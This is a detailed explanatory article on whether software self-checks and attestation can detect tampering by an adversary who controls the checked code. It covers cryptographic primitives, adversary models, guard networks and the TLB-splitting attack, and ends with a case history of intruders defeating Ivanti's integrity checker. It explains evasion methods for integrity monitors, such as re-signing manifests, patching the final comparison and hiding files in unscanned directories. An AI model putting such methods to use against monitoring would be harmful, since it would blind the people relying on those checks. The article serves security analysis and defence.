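# Can software self-checks detect tampering by an adversary who controls the checked code?

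## Self-checks, attestation and four kinds of adversary

A software self-check tests whether anyone has altered a program. Either the program itself or other software on the same machine runs the check. An adversary who controls the program may also control the check and its result.

A rented server might send its customer the same message every morning, "all software unaltered." *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial by Asokan and Paverd on how one machine can judge another's software, examines what the recipient can conclude from a similar message, a sensor reading of 23.5 degrees Celsius. A protected channel stops an attacker on the network from forging the reading. It doesn't protect against malware on the sensor, which can send a false reading through the same channel, or against someone with physical access to the device. The server's message has the same weakness. Even a thoroughly compromised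 server can send the same message as an intact one, because an intruder who rewrites the software can keep the part that sends it. To be useful against that intruder, the report has to depend on something the intruder cannot fake.

### The cryptographic pieces

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length, the digest. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two properties that such a function should have: it is infeasible to find an input that yields a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. According to NIST's standard for hash functions, any change to the input will very probably change the digest. So if someone edits one character of the server's main program, its digest will no longer match the one the vendor published. But computing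 a digest requires no secret, so the intruder can do it too, and the comparison is reliable only if the expected digest is kept where the intruder can't change it.

A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For example, a vendor signs an update, and the server checks the signature before installing it. The public key need not be secret, but, in NIST's words, "its integrity must be maintained". An intruder who replaces the vendor's public key on the server with their own can sign altered code, and the check will pass.

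A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares. The server could tag its morning line this way, with a key that only it and the customer hold. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST specification, point out that a MAC's assurance, unlike a signature's, does not transfer to third parties. The tag shows only that someone with the key produced it, so an intruder who can read the key off the server's disk can also produce valid tags.

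A challenge is a fresh random value that the questioner sends and that the answer must incorporate, so an intruder cannot reuse an old answer. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in their literature review *Remote Attestation*, explain that without a challenge, an adversary can send a device a forged request before infecting it, save the valid answer, and hand it over when the real request arrives.

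In this field, a measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or data, used as evidence of what is present. An example is the hash of the server's operating system kernel at boot. The prover is the machine whose software is in question, and the verifier is the party that judges the evidence. The adversary is assumed not to control the verifier. Here the server is the prover and the customer's own computer is the verifier. Attestation is evidence sent to a verifier.

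De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, set out how these pieces usually fit together. The verifier sends a challenge. The prover computes an authenticated check over a fixed region of its memory and returns the result, and the verifier compares that result with the one that a valid memory state would give. With a MAC, the answer is

H = MAC_K(Chal || AR)

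where K is the shared key, Chal the challenge, AR the contents of the attested region, and || means that one string follows the other. Everything rests on K. The usual threat model grants the adversary all the software on the prover. If ordinary software could read K, the intruder could keep a clean copy of the original program, compute H over the copy, and send a flawless answer from an altered machine. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon therefore require that no software reach the key except privileged attestation code that nobody can change, and they conclude that this takes some hardware support.

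Self-attestation is attestation that software on the prover produces without a protected key or component. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the prover into a part that measures and a part that is measured. It assumes enough isolation between the two that the measured part cannot forge evidence about itself. Self-checks often lack this isolation because they put both parts in the same program, or in two programs under the same administrator.

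Any such arrangement starts from a root of trust, a component whose correct behaviour the check assumes and cannot itself establish. On the server, it might be a small piece of start-up code in read-only memory that measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel. NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry defines the term as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". An Estonian terminology site's entry on *root of trust*, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, requires the component to always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Software can fill this role, but then, according to NIST's *Roots of Trust* project page, a vulnerability in any component beneath it can undermine every protection that relies on that component.

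### Two hardware components

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores measurements and signs them. As Asokan and Paverd describe it, each piece of software measures the next one during start-up and sends the digest to the chip before launching it. The chip folds each digest into a running total. It can later sign that total together with a verifier's challenge, using a private key that it protects. Birkholz and colleagues add that another component has to supply the measurements, because the TPM doesn't collect them itself, so the verifier has to trust that component too.

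A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and signs a measurement of the program. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), calls the isolated program an enclave and encrypts the contents of its memory before they leave the chip. The measurement covers only the enclave's code and configuration, so it can't be used to detect a compromised operating system running underneath a genuine enclave.

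### Four adversaries

A claim of tamper detection is of little use unless it specifies the adversary. Published taxonomies tend to sort adversaries by how close they get to the device. Banks and colleagues list five: a remote attacker, a local one who can interfere with the device's communication, and three physical attackers, each more intrusive than the last. For self-checks, it matters more whether the adversary controls the checker, so the four labels below sort adversaries by that. The labels are this reference's own, not standard terms.

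A **file-level adversary** can alter stored code or model weights but not the program that checks them. In the typical case, an attacker replaces a file on a download site, and the user's intact installer hashes it and compares the digest with one from a source the attacker could not reach. Ordinary hashes and signatures work well against this adversary. But if the user skips the check and runs the file with administrative rights, the attacker may soon control the checker too.

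A **software-level adversary**, such as an intruder with full administrative rights on the server, controls all software on the prover, including the checker, but not the hardware. The intruder can replace the comparison with a line that always returns "match", or feed the checker a clean copy of the file, without breaking the hash function. Separating the checker from its target with ordinary operating-system isolation helps little, since the intruder controls the operating system. Birkholz and colleagues accordingly place process isolation at the low end of their range of protections, with TEEs in the middle and chips hardened against physical attack at the top.

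An **assisted adversary** is a software-level adversary who can also use another, faster computer over the network while the check runs. The extra computer helps only against schemes whose answer doesn't depend on a key locked inside the prover. Timed checksums are the main example. They depend partly on how fast the prover answers, and the faster machine can compute the answer and pass it back. Designers of software-only schemes generally exclude this adversary by assumption. Banks and colleagues list among the usual premises that the prover communicates with no other device during the protocol, and Asokan and Paverd call this premise "adversarial silence". It may be reasonable for an isolated sensor, but it is a strong assumption for a server in a data centre.

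A **hardware-level adversary** can also open, probe or modify the machine. The obvious example is the operator who owns the server. For the customer, this may be the most important case, because the operator's software is often what the customer wants to check. Yet the attestation literature leaves out this adversary more often than any other. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, describe the exclusion of physical attacks as standard in protocols that check a single prover. The reason, according to Banks and colleagues, is that a protocol alone cannot feasibly defend against such attacks, though tamper-resistant coatings and similar measures can make them harder. A security proof for an attestation scheme may therefore be correct and still not cover an adversary with physical access to the machine.

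### The check-to-use gap

Even an accurate check shows only the state of the software when the check ran. The software can change during the check-to-use gap, the time between checking it and using it. If the server hashes a program file at 9:00 and starts the program at 9:05, an intruder has five minutes to swap the file. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

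Malware can evade repeated checks by being present only between them, as De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show with an example about electricity sensors. The malware changes a sensor's program so that it reports false consumption, then restores the expected program just before the daily or monthly check. Keeping the schedule secret does not solve this, because the malware can watch the channel that carries the requests and erase itself when it sees one coming. Banks and colleagues describe a challenge as the common countermeasure to time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) attacks, but it only stops the variant in which the adversary replays an old answer. In the sensor example, every request carries a fresh challenge, and the sensor's answer is accurate because the malware has already erased itself.

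De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose a remedy called RATA, which adds a small hardware component that logs when program memory last changed. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) summarises the version for devices with a clock. The device keeps the time of the latest modification in protected memory and includes it in the attestation answer, and the verifier compares it with the time of the last authorised update. If the logged time is later, someone has changed the program since that update, even if the program now looks right. A second version, for devices without a trustworthy clock, ties changes to the verifier's own record of when it issued each challenge. With the log, the prover also no longer has to hash its whole program memory in most checks.

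RATA closes this gap only for the time before attestation, and it needs hardware to do so. It lets a verifier establish how long the memory has been in its current state, but not whether it will still be in that state a minute later. Birkholz and colleagues accept as a general limit that a prover's state can always change immediately after it produces its evidence, and that a verifier can at most insist on evidence recent enough for the purpose.

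### Stored, loaded and running

"Is the server's software untampered?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- What is stored? These are the bytes on the disk, which an ordinary file hash covers.
- What was loaded? These are the bytes that went into memory when the program started. They can differ from the file, for instance if an intruder made the system load another one.
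- What is running now? This is the code the processor is executing at present, together with the data that steers it.

People often mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about the next. A program can be altered in memory while its file on disk stays clean, or someone can change the file after the original program has started. TPM attestation addresses the middle question, and Asokan and Paverd list as one of its drawbacks that it "covers only the initial loading of software".

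The third question is the hardest, because an attacker can change what a program does without changing its code. Abera and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calls a privileged routine if the variable `auth` is true and an unprivileged one otherwise. An attacker who exploits a memory error to set `auth` to true can run the privileged routine. Return-oriented programming chains together short fragments of the program's own code to do something its developers never intended. Both attacks leave the code unchanged, so its hash is still correct.

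C-FLAT, their proposal, measures the path that execution takes. Each time the program branches, a protected measuring component hashes the identity of the block of code just executed together with the previous hash, so the final hash is a fingerprint of the whole path. The verifier computes a list of the fingerprints of legitimate paths in advance. A hijacked path produces a fingerprint that is not on the list. Flipping `auth` sends the program down a legitimate path that it should not have taken on that run, so the fingerprint is on the list but differs from the one the verifier should have received.

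The method is a real advance on hashing the binary, but its scope is narrow. Abera and colleagues ran their prototype on a Raspberry Pi and analysed a syringe-pump controller with about 13,000 instructions. They acknowledge that exploring every possible path of a general program is an open problem, so it is hard to see how the method would work for a whole server. It also excludes one class of attack by design. If an attacker redirects a data pointer so that the program reads a private key instead of an ordinary buffer, and the program then sends what it read over the network as usual, both the code and the path are still correct.

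## Hashes and signatures that the checked software verifies itself

Most programs that check themselves lack a protected component like the one C-FLAT relies on. Guardsquare's *Code Checksumming*, a web page from a company that sells protection for mobile apps, describes the usual arrangement. The developer hashes the compiled code and stores the result in the app package. While the app runs, it hashes the same code again and compares the two values. The code, the expected hash and the comparison are therefore all on a phone whose owner may be the adversary.

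Someone who controls the machine can trivially defeat a single self-checking routine, according to *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005). *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) gives the example of a program that asks for a serial number. However elaborate the check on the number is, it ends in one conditional branch, an instruction that selects what runs next based on the result. A cracker overwrites that instruction with an unconditional jump, so the program continues the same way whatever the result.

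### Why a clean verdict tells the observer nothing

Those attacks target particular programs, but a general argument underlies them. Suppose the intruder on the rented server is a software-level adversary, and the server sends its customer the line "all software unaltered" and a hash of its program files.

1. The message is the output of code on the server, and the intruder can rewrite that code.
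2. An honest server computes the message from the original files, plus whatever the customer sent with the request.
3. The intruder can save a copy of the original files before changing anything, and can see the request.
4. So the intruder's code can compute exactly the message that an honest server would send.
5. A customer who sees only the message sees the same thing in both cases, and can't tell an honest server from a tampered one.

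In terms of probability, let p be the customer's estimate, before the message arrives, that someone has tampered with the server. Let q be the chance that a tampered server sends a clean verdict, and assume that an honest server always sends one. After a clean verdict, the probability of tampering is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

An intruder who has read the checking code can make q equal to 1. The expression then reduces to p, the customer's initial estimate. This result doesn't depend on the strength of the hash function, so replacing a weak hash with a strong one doesn't help.

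A designer can repair the check by keeping some of the checking code out of the intruder's reach or by making the answer depend on something the intruder doesn't have. They can also try to make a faked answer arrive noticeably late, which is the idea behind timed checksums.

### Signing the expected hashes

A first fix is for the vendor to sign the list of correct hashes. The intruder can't forge the vendor's signature, so they can't add the hash of an altered file to the list.

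An intruder who controls the server doesn't need to forge the vendor's signature on the list of hashes. The vendor's public key and the routine that uses it are also on the server, as exposed as the list was before it was signed, so the intruder can replace the key or change what the routine returns.

Signatures work when the adversary can't modify the key or the verification routine. Van Oorschot and colleagues mention Windows Update, which uses signed code to authenticate downloaded programs and patches. They regard such mechanisms as useful against third-party attackers and some malicious software, but of little use to a developer who wants to protect an application from the machine's user or administrator.

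### A fresh challenge and the copy attack

The customer can stop the intruder from replaying an earlier answer by sending a new random value, or challenge, each time and asking for a hash of that value followed by the entire contents of memory. But a machine with altered memory can still give the right answer by computing the hash from a clean copy. The 2004 paper on SWATT, a checksum scheme for embedded devices, illustrates this copy attack.

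Suppose a device has eight blocks of memory. Block 0 holds the checker, blocks 1 to 4 hold the program, and blocks 5 to 7 are empty (filled with zeros). An adversary wants to alter the part of the program in block 3. They copy the original contents of any block they change into the empty blocks, and they alter the checker to read those copies instead.

| Block | Original contents | Contents after tampering | What the altered checker hashes |
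|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | checker | altered checker | original checker, from block 5 |
| 1 | program, part 1 | program, part 1 | block 1 |
| 2 | program, part 2 | program, part 2 | block 2 |
| 3 | program, part 3 | altered part 3 | original part 3, from block 6 |
| 4 | program, part 4 | program, part 4 | block 4 |
| 5 | zeros | copy of original checker | zeros |
| 6 | zeros | copy of original part 3 | zeros |
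| 7 | zeros | zeros | block 7 |

The last column, read from top to bottom, matches the column of original contents, so the hash is correct for every challenge the verifier could send. Using the challenge as the key of a keyed hash doesn't prevent this, because the verifier has to send the key to the device, where the altered checker also receives it.

The attack needs spare space, which here comes from blocks 5 and 6, whose original contents are so predictable that the altered checker can supply them without storing them. If a designer filled the empty blocks with random data, the adversary would have to find space elsewhere, which might be hard on a tiny sensor but not on a server with a half-empty disk. The altered checker also has to do a little extra work to decide where to read from, which SWATT is designed to detect by timing the answer.

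Jakobsson (2018), in *Secure Remote Attestation*, calls the general form a data substitution attack. A malicious process computes the checksum of the legitimate process instead of its own. The malicious process may be identical to the legitimate one except for what it does after the verifier approves the result.

### A secret key inside the software

If computing the answer required a key that the intruder did not have, a clean copy of the files would no longer be enough. But a software-level adversary can read any key stored where ordinary software can reach it.

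Developers sometimes try to hide such a key by obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to analyse. In 2001, Chang and Atallah described the security of obfuscation as still a matter of debate. Even good obfuscation may not be enough, because the adversary may not need to extract the key. They can run the original keyed routine on the clean copy without understanding how the routine works. If the routine only reads from fixed addresses, an adversary who controls the operating system can make those addresses return clean data.

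### Programs full of overlapping guards

Another way to break the argument is to make the checking code so hard to find and remove that the adversary can't rewrite it in practice. An early proposal, by Aucsmith in 1996, embeds a small "integrity verification kernel" in the application. As van Oorschot and colleagues describe it, this kernel decrypts and re-encrypts program code as it runs, and periodically verifies digital signatures over the rest of the application. It typically also performs a few operations that the application needs, so an attacker can't simply cut it out. This slows the application, because the cryptography takes a lot of computation and the kernel has to run often to protect anything.

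Later designs replaced the one expensive kernel with many cheap checksums. Chang and Atallah call theirs guards. A guard is a short piece of code, inserted into the finished program, that computes a checksum over some other piece of the program. Their simplest example works on a register that holds the frame pointer, which the program uses to find its local data. Writing w₁ to wₙ for the words of the protected code and c for their expected sum, the guard computes

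pointer ← pointer − c + (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

If the code is intact, the sum equals c and the pointer returns to its original value. A change to the code leaves the pointer wrong, and the program will probably crash later for no obvious reason. The program never compares the sum with an expected value, so the attacker has no comparison to patch.

An attacker can get round a single guard like this in two obvious ways. They can add to one word what they subtract from another, which leaves a plain sum unchanged, so the guard needs a better checksum. They can also delete the whole guard, which leaves the pointer correct. Chang and Atallah deal with deletion by having guards protect other guards. Some guards compute checksums, while others repair damage by overwriting altered code with a clean copy just before it runs. Guards can also form a cycle in which each protects the next, so the attacker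 has to disable all of them at once. Chang and Atallah argue that if every guard is connected to every other in this way, the effort of an attack grows in proportion to the number of guards.

Guards are small enough to use in large numbers. Chang and Atallah show the memory image of one program with 307 of them. They also fitted 25 into the compression tool gzip, 70 into a disassembler and 144 into a video converter, at an average of under 80 bytes each and without making the files larger. A tool installed the guards automatically, following a script, and could arrange them differently in each installation. So an attacker who knows the general method still has to find the guards in a particular program.

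Horne and colleagues proposed a similar network in 2001 and called its checksumming parts testers. Later sections of the program use the testers' results. Ideally, a wrong result causes subtle failures much later in execution, which makes it hard to trace the tester responsible.

These schemes make an attack more laborious, but it is hard to say by how much, because Chang and Atallah discuss security only informally and their experiments concern program size and running time. They also had a commercial interest in the method, which Purdue University had licensed to Arxan, a company both were affiliated with.

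### Reading clean code while executing altered code

Every design so far assumes that the bytes a program reads at an address are the bytes the processor executes from that address. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, write this assumption as

D(x) = I(x)

where D(x) is what the program gets when it reads address x as data, and I(x) is what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from x. They showed that an adversary who controls the operating system can make the two differ.

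The attack exploits virtual memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the operating system maps to physical memory. The processor keeps recently used mappings in a small cache called the translation look-aside buffer (TLB), and most modern processors have separate TLBs for instructions and for data. The adversary's modified operating system loads different mappings into the two TLBs. The processor then fetches altered code from a virtual address, while a guard that reads the same address gets a clean copy.

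In this version of the copy attack, the processor does the redirecting, so the adversary no longer has to alter the checker. All 307 guards can run as designed, each computing the correct checksum of code that the processor never executes.

Wurster and colleagues built the attack for a Linux workstation with an UltraSparc processor and tried it on a program that checksummed its own code. They could easily change what the program did without triggering the check. The redirection added six instructions to the routine that loads missing translations, and van Oorschot and colleagues put the overall slowdown at less than 0.1%. Attackers could already separate code from data by running the program in an emulator, which imitates the processor in software, but emulation was too slow to be practical against programs that depend on speed.

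Adding more guards also doesn't make the attack harder, because the attacker doesn't have to find or understand any of them. They write the kernel code once for a given platform, and it works against every program there that hashes itself, including one protected by Aucsmith's kernel. Disguising the places where guards read the code doesn't help either, because the processor distinguishes data reads from instruction fetches. Van Oorschot and colleagues think an attacker could also use the redirection to record which instructions read the code, and so locate the guards.

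The evidence is stronger for some processors than for others. The first paper covers UltraSparc and x86, and calls the attack generally infeasible on PowerPC, AMD64 and ARM. The second adds a version that should work on all of these processors, by making the processor hand control to the operating system whenever a translation is missing. Van Oorschot and colleagues did not implement this version, but argue that it should work because it relies only on memory hardware features that these processors share. The attack would fail on a processor that didn't distinguish code reads from data reads.

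A program might try to detect the modified operating system, for instance by looking for small changes in its behaviour. Wurster and colleagues expect this to become an arms race that favours attackers, who can change their tools faster than vendors can update installed software. They see more promise in checks that examine the intermediate results of a computation and never read code as data, and in programs that keep changing the relative locations of their code and data. But these methods are either hard to add to existing programs or slow the programs down considerably.

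### Self-modifying code as a defence

In *Strengthening Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code*, Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger (2005) proposed a way to detect the split between code and data. The program overwrites one of its own instructions and then executes it. The new instruction runs on a normal machine. If memory is split, however, the write counts as a data access and goes to the clean copy, so the processor executes the old instruction from the altered page. The program can tell from the result which instruction ran. Jakobsson credits this work with showing that programs can overcome the Wurster attack.

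The adversary can get around this test in at least two ways. Their operating system can intercept writes to the program's code and apply them to both copies, with some loss of speed. Or they can remove the test from the altered copy, since the guards will still read only the clean one. To do that, they first have to find the test, a kind of search that the Wurster attack had made unnecessary. The defence therefore makes this second approach harder, but it falls well short of detecting an adversary who is prepared to search.

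Self-modifying code is also awkward for legitimate programs to use because, as Jakobsson notes, malicious software uses it. It needs memory that is both writable and executable, which some systems restrict for security reasons.

Two decades later, *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (Morse and Kozsik, 2026) combines the idea with a timing check. Several x86 arithmetic instructions have encodings that differ in only a few bits. After reading each word of code, the checksum routine flips some of those bits in its own instructions, depending on the running result, so the next word may be added with a carry, subtracted, or combined in some other way. An attacker who imitates the routine with ordinary code has to track every change, which takes extra time. The program times its checksum and treats a run of slow results as a sign of tampering.

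Morse and Kozsik ran each version 10,000 times on an Intel processor, on a program with 220 KB of code. Their basic handwritten routine took about 7.9 times as long as an imitation in ordinary C++, so an attacker who used the imitation would have had time to spare. But a more elaborate version, which the program generates as it runs, was about 90 times faster than its imitation.

The factor of 90 comes from an imitation that Morse and Kozsik wrote themselves, and a determined attacker might write a faster one. They acknowledge that it is difficult to prove any version optimal, and they assume that no imitation runs as fast as the original. They also assume that the attacker can't find and neutralise all the embedded checks. Against a software-level adversary, this second assumption assumes most of what the scheme would need to show, because the code that reads the clock and the code that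 acts on the result are both on the adversary's machine. Morse and Kozsik present their method as a way to make attacks harder, and they don't claim that it is equivalent to cryptographic attestation.

### What self-checks do detect

The argument against self-checks applies when an adversary controls the checker and knows what it does. Many software problems involve no such adversary.

Accidental corruption is the simplest case, because a failing disk doesn't keep a clean copy of the damaged file to pass the check or patch the routine that hashes it. CodeProject's *Dynamic TEXT Section Image Verification*, a tutorial on checking a program's own code in memory, lists memory and disk faults among the reasons to run such a check, alongside modifications to the program file. The damage could in principle affect the checker too, but it is very unlikely to make it always report success.

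Self-checks also work against an attacker who can replace a program's data files but not the program itself, because the program can hash the files and refuse to load any that have changed. Tripwire, a tool that periodically hashes the files on a disk, applies the same idea to a whole machine. Wurster and colleagues point out that Tripwire relies on a trusted operator to read the results and act on them.

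An intruder with full control could defeat the check in minutes, but one who doesn't know about it won't try. Suppose the customer starts with a 10% estimate that the server is compromised. By the formula for the probability of tampering, a clean verdict lowers that estimate to about 5% if half of all intruders would fake the verdict, and to about 0.6% if only one in twenty would. So a clean verdict from an obscure check can be decent evidence. But nobody knows q, the fraction of intruders who would fake the verdict, and it is likely to rise as the check becomes better known. Attackers have every reason to study a check built into a popular product, and after one of them has automated the bypass, even careless intruders will use it.

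A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. An intruder who controls the checker has little reason to let it report a problem, so a reported mismatch usually means real damage, a clumsy intruder, or an update that someone forgot to record. Failures are therefore worth investigating even on a machine whose passing results can't be trusted.

### The case for raising the attacker's costs

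Defenders of self-checking programs can accept all of this and still think the checks are worthwhile. Chang and Atallah concede that perfect protection looks impossible, since crackers with enough time could analyse a program and rewrite it from scratch. But many developers only need protection to last until they have sold enough copies of a new product. Guards that hold until then are useful even if someone breaks them a week later.

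This is a reasonable argument for a game or a video converter, but it requires that the attack take a lot of work for each new program and that a break matter less as time passes. The Wurster attack threatens the first condition, because attackers can reuse one kernel tool against every program on a platform. The customer of the rented server can't count on the second, because they want to know that the software is intact for as long as they use the server, and a single undetected change could expose their data.

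Van Oorschot and colleagues conclude that self-hashing is not a viable strategy where tamper resistance has to meet a high security standard. How far that applies to ordinary products depends on who controls the operating system. An intruder with full administrative rights on a server can usually modify the kernel, but a phone owner who hasn't broken the phone's own protections can't, so they would still have to find the program's self-checks one at a time.

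## Self-checks on compromised appliances and firmware

Ivanti Connect Secure, formerly sold as Pulse Connect Secure, is a network appliance that gives employees remote access to their organisation's internal systems. Intruders have been breaking into these appliances since at least June 2020. In March 2021 Ivanti released a self-check for them, the Integrity Checker Tool (ICT). There is an unusually long public record of how this tool has performed against real intruders, many of whom had full control of the machine.

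Customers depend on this tool more than they would if the appliance were an ordinary server, because they can't log in and inspect it themselves when they suspect an intrusion. According to Eclypsium's *Flatlined*, a laboratory study of the appliance's firmware, Ivanti encrypts the firmware, removes administrative shell access and prohibits customers from doing forensics outside its official tools.

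### What the two versions check

The external version is a separate package that the customer runs on the appliance. Eclypsium decrypted six of these packages and found SHA-256 digests of the system files for hundreds of product versions, along with a script that checks the file system against them. The tool is external only in that the customer can fetch a fresh copy, which an intruder hasn't had a chance to edit in advance. It still runs on the suspect machine and relies on that machine to return the real file contents.

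The internal version is built into recent releases and scans every two hours by default. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, describes how it works. The tool reads a manifest of expected files and their SHA-256 digests, then looks for new or modified system files. A signature protects the manifest, but the public key for checking it is in the same directory, on the appliance's own disk.

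Eclypsium found that the external tool also skips more than a dozen directories, including all of `/data`, a storage partition that survives reboots. When they compared the oldest package they had, from April 2021, with the newest, from January 2024, the only real difference was that the newer one excluded more files and folders. Eclypsium suspect that Ivanti added the exclusions because customers had reported false alarms.

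To test the gap, Eclypsium put a copy of Sliver, a toolkit for controlling compromised machines remotely, in a folder on `/data`, which the checker doesn't scan. The checker reported a clean system, even though nobody had tampered with it and it worked as written. The test shows that an intruder can store tools on the appliance unnoticed, but not that the intruder can run them unnoticed. Eclypsium hadn't established whether Sliver could start at boot without a change to a file that the checker scans.

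### 2021: the tool reveals intrusions

The tool worked well in its first campaign. *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers break-ins at US government agencies, critical infrastructure operators and private companies. The intruders had edited the product's own files to add web shells, which are hidden pages that let an attacker run commands on a server. After some customers noticed unusual activity, Ivanti released the tool on 31 March 2021, and several affected organisations then ran it and confirmed the intrusion.

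These intruders could change system files, so they could probably have interfered with a checker too. But the alert dates some of their commands to 19 January, ten weeks before the tool's release. They had altered files without knowing that anyone would soon hash them. In the formula for the probability of tampering, q was low because few intruders had yet prepared a false clean result.

Even then, a clean result could mislead. CISA warned that the tool examined only the running version of the software. An update moves the old version to a second partition, so a customer who updated before scanning could miss evidence there. The next update overwrites the old version, along with any evidence in it.

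### 2024: intruders edit the checker and hide outside its scan

The intruders in the next large campaign knew about the tool. The security firm Volexity discovered the campaign in December 2023, when it saw suspicious movement between machines on a customer's network. In January, Rapid7 (2024) passed on a warning from Ivanti, which had seen adversaries "attempting to manipulate" the internal checker. Ivanti was advising customers to use the external one.

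Security Intelligence's *exploitation of exposed ivanti vulnerabilities*, which reports the findings of IBM's X-Force team, describes one such manipulation that changed a single function in the checker's main script so that the checker always reported zero detected changes. This is the attack on the final comparison that Chang and Atallah described in 2001.

Another group left the verdict alone and made use of the exclusions. Lin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Edge, Part 3*, another Mandiant report, describe how it hid a web shell called BUSHWALK:

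1. The intruders kept an encrypted copy of BUSHWALK in a directory that the checker doesn't scan.
2. When they needed it, they sent the appliance a web request with a slightly misspelt browser name. Code that they had planted earlier recognised the request, decrypted BUSHWALK and put it in place of a legitimate file.
3. The same code added that file to the internal checker's list of exclusions.
4. A second request, with a different misspelling, restored the original file, reset its timestamp and removed the entry from the list.

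Lin and colleagues point out that the internal tool can't detect a change that someone makes and reverses between two scans. This is the same check-to-use gap as in the electricity-sensor example. Here the two-hour interval gave the intruders plenty of time, and the entry in the exclusion list kept them from being detected if a scan started while BUSHWALK was active.

The most direct evidence against the tool comes from *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, a joint advisory (AA24-060B) that CISA issued on 29 February 2024 with the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In several investigations, both the internal checker and the external one then in use failed to detect the compromise. Investigators found web shells on appliances where neither version had reported any mismatched files. Some intruders also overwrote files and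 reset timestamps to return the appliance to a "clean state". Investigators identified the malicious files by examining copies of memory and disk alongside the tool's results.

CISA also tested the tool on a virtual version of the appliance in a closed laboratory network. Its researchers used the published flaws to gain full control and kept it through factory resets and upgrades, while the checkers continued to show a clean installation. To rule out such an intruder, a customer would have to decrypt the appliance's disk partition and compare it with a fresh installation, which the advisory says is not easy. The advisory recommends buying appliances that customers can restore from trusted media, because if the software can modify its own validation tool, only returning the device to the manufacturer can re-establish a root of trust.

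### Ivanti's reply

Ivanti disputed the laboratory finding. It knew of no case in which an intruder kept access after a customer installed the security updates and performed a factory reset. It also argued that CISA's technique wouldn't work on a live appliance because a remote attacker who tried it would lose the connection.

The first claim has some independent support. Lin and colleagues analysed malware that tried to write itself into the factory-reset image. It failed because an update had left the running system and the reset image with different encryption keys, which its developers hadn't allowed for. Mandiant and Ivanti examined one affected appliance after a reset and found no trace of the malware. These findings are reassuring about this malware, but one appliance and one programming oversight are weak evidence that no other attacker could have succeeded.

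The reply also barely addresses detection. It concerns whether an intruder can survive a reset, while CISA's field investigations concern whether the checker would reveal an intruder who is already there. Ivanti itself describes the tool as a snapshot that "cannot necessarily detect" activity after an intruder has restored the appliance to a clean state, and it recommends continuous monitoring as well. The lack of known cases would be more convincing if customers had a way to look for them that depended less on the disputed tool.

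Both sides agreed that customers should keep using the external checker. The advisory recommended running an improved version that Ivanti had released two days earlier. When this version finds new or modified files, it gives customers an unencrypted snapshot so they can inspect the files themselves, away from the appliance.

### 2025: the intruders sign their own list

In December 2024, intruders began to exploit a new flaw, CVE-2025-0282, and this time they could pass the internal check in full. Wolfram and colleagues analysed two of the intruders' programs. PHASEJAM altered several system files and replaced their old digests in the manifest with newly calculated ones. SPAWNANT did the same, then generated a new key pair, signed the altered manifest with the private key, and installed the public key next to it.

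After that, the public key is the intruder's, and every step of the check succeeds. The files match the manifest, the manifest matches its signature, and the signature matches the key.

PHASEJAM also faked the appliance's upgrades. When an administrator started one, the malware blocked it and displayed a convincing thirteen-step progress report. The appliance then reported the new version number while still running the old, vulnerable software.

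Yet the tool helped to expose this campaign. Wolfram and colleagues report that Ivanti and its customers identified the compromise through the tool's output and commercial monitoring products. In one example, an external scan on a compromised appliance performed fewer steps than a complete scan should. Only an administrator who knew how many steps to expect could tell from this that something was wrong. Intruders who try to defeat a self-check can make mistakes, so it was worth running the tool and reading its output carefully.

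In March, CISA (2025) announced an analysis of RESURGE, a later program from the same family as SPAWNANT. The full analysis, CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)*, covers files from a critical infrastructure operator's appliance. RESURGE combines the two earlier methods by signing an altered manifest with a new key and editing the checker's scripts so that they no longer count mismatched or new files. It can also modify the appliance's encrypted boot image, because it can extract the encryption key from the operating system kernel on the same machine. The encryption therefore did not protect the image from an adversary who controlled the machine that decrypted it.

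Some changes targeted the checker's other output, a list of the appliance's network connections. A related program used to appear in that list because its parts communicated through a local network port. JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, found in *SPAWNCHIMERA Malware* (2025) that a new version used a different kind of local channel, which may not appear there.

By this point, officials gave little weight to a clean result. For the 2025 flaw, CISA told organisations to run the internal checker and search connected systems for signs of an intrusion, and then factory-reset the appliance even if they found nothing.

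### 2026: nothing on disk to find

CISA updated its analysis of RESURGE a year later, in February 2026. The malware stays dormant until a remote operator connects, which helps it evade routine scans, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *CISA report updates findings on RESURGE malware attacks*. Snow (2026), writing for water utilities, reports CISA's assessment that copies may still be undetected on appliances.

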